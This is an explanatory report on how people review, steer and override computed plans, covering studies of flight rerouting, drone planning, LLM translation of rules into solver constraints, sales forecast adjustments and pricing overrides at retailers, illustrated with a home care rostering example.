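The study suggests that adjustable goals may help people keep track of what is going on. It found no sign that they improve the plans, although with about ten people per group it could easily have missed a small difference. It also did not test whether people can choose well between a weight of 0.6 and one of 0.7. Higher confidence is hard to interpret when performance is the same. Being able to combine goals did not make the software transparent to everyone. One participant in that group wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

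### Knowledge that no weight can express

The participants in these experiments could only change how much the existing goals counted. Sometimes a human planner knows a fact that the model cannot represent. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (Singh, Miller and Reid, 2021), 24 people saw computed plans for drones that had to photograph ships and visit sites at sea. They then received news of this kind, such as fog over two squares of the map. For each of six tasks, they drew up their own plan and wrote what they would tell the software to make it produce a similar one.

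The researchers translated these instructions into formal constraints by hand, and the solver planned again. They scored the plans by expected return, the average reward a plan would earn given the uncertainties. For example, each completed goal added 20 points and each action subtracted one. The new plans scored 10.2% higher than the original ones on average. Only nine of the 144 sets of instructions failed to improve the plan, and one made it worse because the participant had misunderstood the news.

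This gain measures the value of information that the solver lacked. It doesn't show that people plan better than software, and the new plans were still 8.2% below the best possible score on average. In the fog task, the solver did slightly better than the people who had instructed it. Many participants planned to fly three squares further after taking a photograph, but their instruction only ruled out photographs in the fog, so the solver was free to find a better square and a shorter route. In another task, the participants' own plans scored higher because their instructions had not controlled the drones as intended.

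Telling the solver what to avoid can therefore work better than telling it what to do, but the resulting plan may surprise the person who gave the instruction. A home care coordinator could say that nobody should use the lift at Mill Court tomorrow and get back a roster that differs in a dozen places. She would also be at a disadvantage compared with the participants, who had no time limit and had experts to translate their words. More than half of the participants had a qualification in computer science.

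In the 1990s, a Dassault Aviation workshop that made about 1,000 aircraft parts a week gave its operator no quick way to add such knowledge. Every night, software grouped the parts to cut from each metal sheet. Every morning, the operator changed the groups to fit the real state of the shop floor, and each change required a new batch run. Esquirol, Lopez and colleagues (1997), who studied the workshop in *Constraint-Oriented Cooperative Scheduling for Aircraft Manufacturing*, proposed that the operator place the parts while the computer checked thousands of constraints and warned of any choice that made a delivery date impossible. They built only a mock-up, so the case is better evidence of the problem than of the solution.

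### Settings that nobody has revisited

A parameter can be right when someone sets it and wrong a year later. Factories offer some of the best field evidence because many use material requirements planning (MRP), which works backwards from planned production to calculate what to order and when. *Safety Stock versus Safety Time in MRP Controlled Production Systems* identifies two settings that managers control and that determine how well such a system performs: the lead time, which is the time allowed between placing an order and receiving the goods, and the safety stock, which is the reserve the system is meant to keep. Suitable values depend on forecast accuracy, variation in processing times, congestion in production, and the costs of holding stock and running out, all of which can change.

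Suppose a factory uses 40 valves a week and keeps a safety stock of 30. The system assumes a lead time of two weeks and times each order to arrive just as stock falls to 30, but the supplier now needs three weeks. The valves arrive a week late, and by then the factory has needed another 40 and is ten short. The planner who approved the order would have seen nothing wrong with it, because the quantity, supplier and date were all as usual.

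*A longitudinal study of material planning applications in manufacturing companies* draws on surveys of Swedish manufacturers in 1993, 1999 and 2005. The companies commonly set order quantities and safety stocks by judgement and experience, and reviewed their planning parameters relatively infrequently. Judgement isn't necessarily a bad way to set a value. The surveys are old, but Ahmed and Bergqvist (2022) wrote in a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology that Swedish surveys still pointed to a need to investigate how companies set these parameters and how often they review them.

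In home care, the equivalents are visit lengths, travel allowances and the list of each client's usual carers. Default values are particularly likely to become outdated, because the service may not know that it chose them. With a date and a name beside each value, the coordinator could at least see whether "30 minutes" was measured last month or entered by the supplier before the first client joined.

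### From a planner's words to weights and constraints

Numerical settings can be hard to use. In the user study for *VeriPlan* (2025), a planning tool based on a language model, 12 people used a slider to set, as a percentage, how strictly the software should follow each rule. Most valued the flexibility, but four could not tell what a given percentage did, and some guessed. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the percentages with two categories: rules that the plan must keep and preferences that it may miss. Its 12 participants, who planned things like a holiday or a wedding, found the two categories together more useful and satisfying than strict rules alone.

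In some AI planning tools, the user writes a rule in ordinary words and a language model translates it into a formal one. Lee and colleagues examined the translations of 36 strict rules. Thirteen used a wrong name for a condition, an error that software could often repair, and four had lost a logical connection. One user required that the cook get at least one snack during the cooking. The translation required only a snack at some point, so a plan that served it the next day would have passed the check.

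Another difficulty is that a preference stated in words may not include the number that the solver needs. Goel and colleagues tested this with 15 nurse rostering problems. They replaced the original weights of 1, 2 and 3 with "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers", and described a weight of 100 as "far more serious". The best methods found an optimal roster for 9 of the 15 problems from the words alone. The best method found one for 14 when the researchers also supplied the numbers.

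Counting all six misses as mistranslations would be unfair. As Goel and colleagues point out, the weights 3, 14, 86 and 1,592 would put the preferences in the same order as 1, 2, 3 and 100. But the two sets can lead to different rosters, because one strong preference outweighs 28 slight ones under the first set and equals only three under the second. A nurse who "strongly prefers" a free Sunday hasn't said how many colleagues' slight preferences that is worth. The language model has to pick a number, and that choice settles a question of fairness that the manager should decide.

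The best method reached the correct result on 88.5% of all 355 test problems, which also covered travel planning and ranked preferences. Some of its errors would be hard to spot in a finished plan. It turned "the one thing we will not trade" into a hard constraint, although in context the phrase described the top preference. It also combined ranked preferences and costs into a single weighted sum, so a lower cost could outweigh a preference that should have come first.

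*SemOPT* (2026) calls this kind of mistake a semantic error, meaning that the program runs and returns an answer but the model behind it does not match what the user asked for. Typical examples in *OptArgus* (2026) include a reversed sign in the objective function and an exact requirement weakened to "at most". If a client needs exactly two carers for lifting, "at most two" would let the solver send only one. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025) adds that language models miscalculate parameters and leave out constraints that the text only implies.

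Error messages don't catch most of these problems. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of the field, only 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors, which these messages can help fix. *NLData2Opt* (2026), which tests models that must also derive parameters from data, likewise finds that more programs run than give the right answer. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) audited 750 cases in which a generated program returned an impossible solution and traced every one to a mistranslation of the problem's wording.

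A planning system can produce a correct answer from a wrong mathematical model. If the translation has dropped the rule that one carer finishes at three, today's roster may happen to respect it anyway, and the error will show only on a busier day. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compared the mathematical descriptions that language models of six sizes wrote for 3,034 problems with the programs they produced. The description and program matched in 43.2% of outputs, and only 25.2% both matched and gave the correct answer. An automatic method of checking and repair raised these figures to 88.2% and 40.2%. When a person approves the description before the solver runs, that approval gives little assurance about the plan if the program does something else.

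How often the translation goes wrong depends heavily on the task. The language model in *APEX* made no mistakes, but it was adjusting a working model of a small invented factory. Writing a whole model from a text leaves more room for error. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), a team of agents was tested with three different language models on three standard scheduling problems. The agents formulated the problems correctly in all 27 runs, but only 22 of the resulting programs were correct as generated. A coordinator adding one rule to an existing roster is closer to the *APEX* case, though a real service has messier rules than an invented factory.

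Leaving out the solver is a poor alternative. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) asked 13 language models to write complete schedules for 1,132 problems without a solver. The best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied all the hard constraints in 55.9% of cases, and the average was 15.2%. Some models broke a different number of constraints when the same constraints were listed in a different order.

Designers can reduce the risk by limiting what the language model may change. In the workforce scheduling engine, the model extracts information from the text, and templates written by experts supply the mathematics. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) compares two kinds of assistant for choosing school start times. One could rewrite the optimisation model, and it changed the rule that every school gets exactly one start time so that one school could have none. The other could use only a fixed set of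 tools, none of which allowed this change. But a fixed set of tools also excludes legitimate requests that its designers did not foresee, and these are often what the planner wants to add.

A planner can test a translated rule without reading any code. The survey describes a method, *ReLoop*, that changes the value in a constraint and checks whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the constraint is probably missing. A coordinator who has asked for one carer to finish by three could run the roster again with noon instead. If that carer still has afternoon visits, the rule never reached the solver. The change has to be large, because a small change to a limit that isn't affecting the roster would make no difference even if the rule were there.

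## Does it matter whether people plan first or see the system's plan first?

Once the goals and limits are set, the coordinator can open the solver's roster and look for faults, or she can first work out for herself where the difficult visits should go. Either way, she then decides whether to approve the roster, but she may have noticed different things, because building a plan makes a person look up facts that someone reading a finished plan can skip.

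Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from airline pilots. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 pilots to reroute four flights around bad weather. All the pilots had the same map and weather data, but the software proposed routes to only some of them.

### Three versions of one flight-planning tool

The pilots worked for eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the software, then worked through the cases while thinking aloud. The software showed the current weather and a forecast for one hour later. For any route, it calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the altitudes that would burn the least fuel.

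Ten pilots could only sketch routes, clicking on one navigation point after another until they reached the destination. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten saw a computed route as soon as each case opened. The default limits for that route allowed no turbulence or rain, but these pilots could change the limits or sketch their own route.

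The table gives the number of pilots out of ten in each group.

| Case and measure | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: chose the more efficient northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2: worked out routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3: chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
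| 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4: chose the shorter northern side | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4: worked out routes in more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### What sketching made pilots notice

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms too high to fly over lay between Portland and the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went north of it. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a computed route took it, and it passed close to the storm. Only two of the sketchers chose that route, while six stayed further north. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.004).

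Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one navigation point, DPR, where pilots sketching a route had to choose between turning south towards the destination and continuing along the northern side. To decide, they zoomed in and saw how close the southern turn came to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north than expected.

Most pilots with a computed route looked at it on a map of the whole country. They compared its fuel and time with the original route's, saw no storm in the way and accepted it. They could also have zoomed in on DPR, but they had no decision to make there.

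Layton and colleagues prefer this account to saying that the pilots relied too much on the computer, because it gives designers something to change. Before the experiment, they expected computed routes to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not realise that this would matter in Case 1.

The sketchers' extra caution had no proven benefit here, because both the computer's route and the wider detours were reasonable. Two sketchers also left the original route later than they should have, which used extra fuel.

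### Where the computer's route helped

Case 2 was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, with another line of storms in the way. The southern side looked appealing because the storm was smaller there, but it had headwinds, while the northern side had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, using about 3% more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north.

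Sketching drew pilots' attention to the next leg and the nearest storm in Case 1, but in Case 2 three sketchers had not opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds. Eight of the ten sketchers worked out routes on both sides, more than in either other group, yet they made the least efficient choices.

Similarly, a coordinator drafting a roster could think carefully about who should visit Mrs Berg and still miss a combination of carers that would save an hour of driving.

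### When the suggestion was poor

Layton and colleagues chose Case 3 because the computer's suggestion was bad. Storms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some reaching 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's ceiling of 33,000. The suggested route went east, between two severe storms that could merge. The solver made no allowance for forecast error, so it classed the gap as safe.

The default limits contributed to the problem. They allowed no turbulence or rain, so the solver returned the eastern route. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the solver returned a better route to the west. Pilots in the automatic group saw the eastern route first because someone had set strict weather limits, which sound safer, as the default.

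Four of them accepted the computer's suggestion, but not blindly. Nine of the ten had worked out routes in more than one direction. Several found the western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They saw no other plausible route, so they went back to the computer's suggestion. They showed no sign of having considered what would happen if the eastern forecast was wrong. One later said he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected.

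Sketching did not reliably protect pilots either. One sketcher arrived at the same eastern route by himself. At each navigation point, he chose the leg that kept him away from the nearest storm, and he never compared the entire eastern and western routes. Planning one leg at a time had helped pilots in Case 1 but misled him here. Another sketcher flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms, burning 24% more fuel than the western route required. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route.

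In Case 4, the three designs made little difference. A single storm near Dallas was moving slowly north-east. Passing it to the north was slightly quicker and used about 2% less fuel, but ten of the 30 pilots went south to be surer of avoiding it. Layton and colleagues accept both choices as reasonable. A tool that shows only the route using the least time and fuel would hide this choice from a pilot who is willing to use more of both for greater safety.

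### How far the evidence goes

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same pilots, says that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". In Case 3, this meant four pilots in one group of ten and one in the other. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about three times in ten (p of about 0.30), so the experiment can't rule out chance in this case.

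There is much firmer evidence that a computed route changes what people examine and choose. Whether it makes their choices worse depends on how good the route is. In Case 2, where the computer's route was good, pilots who could get a computed route chose better than those who could not.

The experiment also leaves the question of order partly open, because the group that sketched routes never saw the computer's. The other two groups differed in whether they had to ask for a computed route, but this made little difference to their choices in Cases 1 and 3. A pilot who asks for a route straight away also sees the system's plan before making one. The results are therefore better evidence of the effect of having a computed route than of the effect of seeing it early or late.

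*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan and change flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) considers the pilots and dispatchers together. "Brittleness" is the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate or represent properly. Designers often rely on a person in the loop to catch these failures.

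According to Smith, a suggestion that arrives early in a person's own evaluation can influence how they assess the situation and compare alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision. The experiment with dispatchers extends the evidence beyond pilots, but it used the same three designs, so it also had no group that planned first and then saw the computer's route.

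In 1994, Layton and colleagues concluded that full automation of this kind of flight planning would remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They thought computers had no adequate methods for reasoning about uncertain events or weighing safety against cost and comfort. That was a judgement about the technology of the time. The solver in Singh and colleagues' drone experiment, for example, allowed for uncertainty. But a modern solver can still lack other relevant information, and a person reviewing its plan may have no reason to check for it.

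### Software that checks a person's own plan

The person can also write the plan while the software checks it. *RADAR*, a prototype for fire chiefs, works this way. Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, divide a plan into three parts:

plan = steps already sent out + steps the chief proposes + steps still missing

The software knows what each step requires. To send an ambulance to a fire, for instance, the chief needs an available ambulance and a road that connects the hospital to the site. *RADAR* uses this knowledge in several ways:

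- It checks whether the chief can carry out each proposed step at that point in the plan.
- It repairs a faulty plan by adding steps, while keeping the chief's own steps in their original order.
- It completes an unfinished plan by suggesting the missing steps.
- If nobody can reach the goal with the available resources, it looks for a small set of changes that would make the goal possible.

The chief can undo a repair or reject a rule behind it. In one example, the software has two rules the chief does not know about, which require him to alert the fire station's head before sending out rescuers or large fire engines. He accepts the rule for rescuers and rejects the one for engines, and the software produces a new plan accordingly.

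Fire chiefs are hard to recruit for experiments, so Grover and colleagues tested a similar system, *iPass*, with 56 university students. Each student had to draw up two study plans, with 20 minutes for each, that followed rules about credits, required courses and supervisors. One group had detailed checks, one had suggestions, one had both and one had neither. All students could find out whether a finished plan was valid, but only those with detailed checks could see what was wrong with it.

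Students with both kinds of help finished significantly faster than those with neither, but neither kind produced a significant improvement by itself. Students who could ask for suggestions did so about four times on average, then deleted many of the suggested items and added others. They seem to have used the suggestions as drafts. They opened the explanations less than once per person on average. In their comments, participants tended to prefer the detailed checks to the suggestions because the checks pointed to specific mistakes when someone was stuck, though this preference was not statistically significant.

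These results support checking as a way to save time, but they provide little evidence about whether it catches the software's own mistakes. The students were following written rules that the software also had. In Case 3, a checker that treated the forecast as certain would have approved the eastern route, whether a pilot or the solver had proposed it. Grover and colleagues also did not compare *iPass* with a version that gave students a complete plan at the start.

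With this approach, the coordinator of a home care service could place the five or six visits she knows most about and let the software fill in the rest. If she gives Mrs Berg's visit to a carer who cannot get there by nine, the software warns her straight away. She still has to know for herself that Mrs Berg's daughter will be waiting, unless someone has entered that in the software.

### Help before the recommendation

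A system can also support a decision without proposing an answer at the start. When a flight cannot continue to its destination, perhaps because a passenger is seriously ill, the pilots have to choose another airport. Even on uneventful flights, they keep track of nearby airports so that they have a backup. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built a tool to support this monitoring and tested it with 32 professional pilots.

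They compared four versions. The first recommended up to three airports once the pilot had entered the type of emergency. It evaluated airports by criteria that the pilot could edit, such as the fuel left on arrival. The second gave small hints throughout the flight about possible problems at surrounding airports, but made no recommendations. The third gave hints during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency. The fourth had no AI support and showed only the basic map and airport information.

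Zhang and colleagues distinguish between reasoning forwards and backwards. A pilot reasoning forwards starts from the weather, the aircraft and the passengers and works towards an airport, while one reasoning backwards starts from a recommended airport and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. They expected the hints to encourage forward reasoning and reduce the acceptance of wrong advice, but to slow decisions. They hoped that adding recommendations would recover the lost time.

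The hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and pilots accepted this form of support better. Pilots decided faster when hints were combined with recommendations. That is valuable in an emergency, but it doesn't show that they chose better airports. Zhang and colleagues also found that the support for forward reasoning could be disrupted, so hints do not guarantee that a pilot will keep thinking independently.

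The combined version comes closer than the 1994 experiment to testing what happens when people think first and see a recommendation later. By the time a recommendation appears, the pilot has had a chance to follow the situation at the surrounding airports. But the pilot may not have chosen an airport yet, so the combined version still doesn't test what happens when people compare their own finished plan with the system's.

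Other researchers have tested the order more directly by showing advice only after people make an initial decision. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an effective way to get people to engage with the advice, but users like it less. It also leaves them without help with the first decision, which is often the hardest part. Most research on AI recommendations used simple, artificial tasks and participants without specialist knowledge, so it is hard to know how much a coordinator with 30 visits to plan would benefit.

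Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, recommends supporting the steps that lead to a decision and introducing recommendations towards the end. The help should come in small pieces that people can use as needed. This matters most for hard decisions, where Zhang found people especially likely to accept wrong advice.

### When a language model writes the first draft

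Language-model agents usually start by writing their own plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju studied 248 people who used such an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan step by step and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether users took part in the planning and in the execution.

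The agents worked well when the plan was good and users helped carry it out when necessary. But plans that only looked plausible could easily lead people to misjudge how far to trust the agent. Involvement in planning can mean editing an agent's draft or only approving it. Editing gives the user more influence, but in both cases the user starts from the agent's idea of how to do the task.

### What planning first costs

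If the coordinator planned every visit by hand before opening the solver's roster, she would lose much of the benefit of having a solver. She might spend her evening planning 30 visits and, like the sketchers in Case 2, still overlook a better plan. She might also become attached to her own version. Planning first makes more sense when she knows something the system doesn't and can say which visits it affects.

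She could place those visits, lock them and let the solver arrange the others. She could then run the solver again without the locks to see how much travel time her choices add. If her version needs 14 hours of travel and the unrestricted one needs 13, she can consider whether what she knows about those clients justifies the extra hour. This takes one more run and a few minutes of comparison, and she can still discover that one of her placements was a mistake.

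When the main difficulty is searching through combinations, it makes more sense to start with the solver. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route of each main kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose between them. A home care system could similarly offer one roster with little travel and another with few changes of carer. Layton and colleagues did not test their suggestion, and they warn that people may fixate on the options they see and miss a better one. They also propose a warning when a suggested route passes too close to a developing hazard, but this works only for hazards the designers anticipated.

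Time pressure makes it harder for people to plan first. When a carer calls in sick at ten past seven, the coordinator has little time to draft a roster before asking the system for a new one. The coordinator would have to prepare earlier, as pilots do by keeping track of nearby airports throughout a flight. For example, the system could list the clients whom only one available carer is qualified to visit on the previous afternoon. If that carer then falls ill, the coordinator already knows which visits to check first in the new roster.

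## What happens when planners change or reject the proposed plan?

Planners who can change a computed plan often do. At a food manufacturer in Britain, staff changed 91% of the sales forecasts their software produced, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2007) in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. At a retailer with nearly half a million different parts, managers overrode about 48% of the software's stocking recommendations in one product category. They made the right decision 53% of the time, counting both justified overrides and justified acceptances, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*.

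Field studies have found overrides that raised profits and overrides that lowered them. Much depends on why the planner made the change.

### What 60,000 sales forecasts showed

Sales forecasts are easier to study than most plans because the software's original figure stays on record, so researchers can check both it and the planner's figure against actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, did this for more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes the routine in which staff from marketing, sales, production and logistics met to compare the software's forecasts with what they knew about promotions, customers or the weather, and to agree on final figures.

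In three of the four companies, the changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests staff were too optimistic.

At the three manufacturers, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that the reduction would have been more than 20 points if staff had made only their downward changes. They think large changes do better than small ones because making a large change takes nerve, so people usually have a good reason for it, such as reliable news of a coming event.

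*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) has since pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, though results varied between data sets. Upward changes again did worse than downward ones, and large downward changes did particularly well.

### Four reasons for an override

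Sometimes the planner has information that the system lacks. At Alibaba's warehouses in China, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. In some cases, they used such information to find a better solution. In others, they were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

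Sun and colleagues then used what they had learned about why workers departed from the plan to change the software. The new version predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, this reduced the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%.

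A planner may also care about a goal that the objective function leaves out. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 item-store combinations in five supermarkets. Store managers regularly moved the software's proposed orders from busy days to quieter ones. They seem to have considered the work of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that fuller shelves could bring, both of which the software ignored. The researchers then built an automatic method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar stock levels. With this method, there was less reason to keep correcting orders by hand.

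At the retailer in the forecasting study, the staff's upward changes roughly doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent empty shelves, which is a higher number than the most likely sales, so it was unfair to judge their figures as sales forecasts. But the staff called these figures "forecasts", so colleagues could easily misread them, and the staff had never worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable.

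Habit is a third cause, and the most detailed case is the fashion chain Zara. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed 374,366 observations of price decisions from seven clearance sales. Before Zara introduced its pricing software, managers cut a price when the stock seemed unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, or when they wanted to merge two price categories so that they had fewer prices to set. The software instead recommended prices to maximise revenue, and in a pilot it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers' pay also depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

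In the winter sale of 2010, managers responsible for Zara's own stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46.4%. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving unchanged. They were more likely to depart from a recommendation when the stock would take longer to sell, as their old rule would have led them to do. Zara later added the revenue figure to the screen, which had no significant effect by itself. When it also added a reference point for judging that figure, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points.

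These percentages don't show how much the software influenced anyone. As Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out, a manager who set the recommended price may already have had that price in mind.

Pressure from other people can have a similar effect to habit. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers' changes helped when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but could do harm when stakeholders pressed for them or incentives rewarded the wrong decisions. For example, a home care coordinator might give the shortest routes to the carers who complain most.

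Finally, some people change a plan to be seen doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin saw many forecast changes so small that they resembled a "calling card". A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on, then get tired, feel they have justified the meeting and let the rest through. This cause has the weakest support of the four because it rests on an anecdote and an interpretation. People can also make small changes to hedge when information is unreliable. Whatever the motive, the drug company's 17 review meetings a month took about 80 hours of managers' time.

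These causes can't be distinguished from a log of overrides unless it includes the reasons for them. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record these reasons, but none of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

### Why comparing changed and unchanged plans misleads

Suppose the home care coordinator changes the roster on 20 days out of 100, always on the worst days, when several carers are ill. Seven visits run late on each of those days, but ten would have run late without her changes, so she prevents 60 late visits in total. On the other 80 days, she leaves the roster alone and two visits run late each day. A manager who compares the two groups sees seven late visits a day with changes and two without, and wrongly concludes that her changes do harm.

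The error can also go the other way. If she had time to change rosters only on quiet days, her changes would look helpful even if they achieved nothing. This selection problem arises because the plans that planners choose to change already differ from the others. Forecasting studies largely avoid it because they can check two forecasts against the same sales. With a roster or a price, nobody sees how the rejected version would have turned out.

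Random assignment solves the problem because, if chance decides which overrides take effect, the two groups will have equally difficult cases on average. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Zalando's algorithm sets discounts separately for each country, seeking the highest profit for a given revenue target. Managers who specialise in one part of the range can then lower the price further. They know about fashion trends that may not appear in the data, but they propose the same discount for every country.

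To separate useful overrides from noise, the researchers scored each proposed discount in advance by comparing the profit margins that the software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. They then blocked some of the discounts at random, without telling the managers involved.

The first experiment ran for 15 days and covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the worst-scoring half of the discounts. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. Profit rose so much partly because some of these products were losing money at the managers' prices.

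The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and included discounts of every score. Blocking managers' discounts cut revenue from the affected products by 38% but had no significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the better-scored half of these overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse-scored half seemed to raise it, though that increase was not statistically significant.

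The score therefore gave Zalando a way to keep many of the useful overrides and stop many of the harmful ones. But it relies on the software's predictions and counts only profit margin. A discount meant to clear a warehouse before the next season could be sensible and still score badly. Two weeks is also too short to see how much stock is left at the end of the season.

### Experiments with the right to override

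Other field experiments tested the effects of allowing or restricting overrides. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of the software's decisions reduced profitability by 5.77% at a car parts retailer. The overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing but lowered them for mature and declining products, for which the software presumably had a longer sales history.

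Five years later, the same two researchers and a colleague reported the opposite overall result in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025). They compared full automation with a system that let merchants at a spare parts chain change the sales forecast before the software calculated the stock. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average. The study covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the web appendix, which also separates the useful information in the merchants' changes from the noise.

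The contrast suggests that planners may do better by correcting an input and letting the solver compute the plan than by changing the finished plan, but neither experiment compared the two approaches directly. In the 2025 study, the fifth of products with the highest margins accounted for about 97% of the gain, and the merchants' changes reduced profits on some low-margin products. More accurate forecasts also did not always lead to higher profits.

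Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a limit on the number of overrides at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. The company uses an algorithm to decide how much of each product to restock. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. The first could not override the algorithm, the second could override it freely, and the third could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

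Letting workers override freely cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limiting them to two reductions cut inventory by 1.28% without hurting sales, and they chose better products for those reductions. The gains were largest among experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for products whose sales were still growing.

Downward changes usually helped in the forecasting studies, but unrestricted downward changes to vending machine orders lost sales. The direction of a change is therefore a poor general guide to its quality. The risk of limiting the number of changes also depends on the work. If the limit stops a vending worker from making a third justified reduction, the company ends up with a few unsold drinks, whereas if it stops a home care coordinator from making a third justified change, an unqualified carer may be sent to a client.

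### When the planner works against the system's aims

All these experiments measured overrides against the company's goals. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the planner doesn't share those goals or doesn't know them. It distinguishes the strategic decision-maker, who introduces a system to achieve certain aims, from the practical decision-maker, who has the final say in each case.

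The main example is a public employment service. Senior officials choose an algorithm that recommends support, such as training, for job seekers. They may want to lower unemployment and reduce inequality between groups. Caseworkers then decide each case. People usually expect them to correct the algorithm's mistakes, but caseworkers can also cancel out the officials' aims, through prejudice or because nobody has explained those aims to them.

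If caseworkers can change any recommendation, officials have no control over which aims the service pursues. Even if caseworkers can change only a small share of recommendations, officials can still choose the wrong algorithm if they ignore how caseworkers will respond to it. Suppose a home care manager wants no more than seven changes of carer a day, but the coordinator usually accepts two more than the limit to shorten the routes. The manager would have to set the limit at five to end up with seven.

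Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrated the argument with 506 records from a standard data set on housing in Boston, using computer models in place of people. They gave the algorithm two fairness goals, each with its own weight. When the practical decision-maker could change only 1% of the decisions, a wide range of weights could have led to the same results. In another test, they split the records between two imaginary offices. Correcting individual decisions to match the recorded outcomes raised accuracy from 45% to 55%, but it also raised one measure of unfairness from 6.65 to 7.99, so a correction that was right for one case could work against a goal for the whole population.

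The test shows that such a conflict is possible but can't show how common it is among real caseworkers. The algorithm that best balanced the goals was also weak, since guessing would have been right about half the time.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on judges in real courts who received risk scores. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, so the judges used them. But the judges' discretion systematically changed the tool's effect, and the public safety improvements its designers had expected did not appear.

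The official aims may be incomplete or unfair. Store managers who moved orders to quieter days made the plan worse by the supermarket software's formula, but they also spared their staff more deliveries than they could manage on the busiest days. In home care, the roster with the least travel might give one carer all the heavy lifting. A coordinator may be right to share out those visits, even though doing so works against the objective function.

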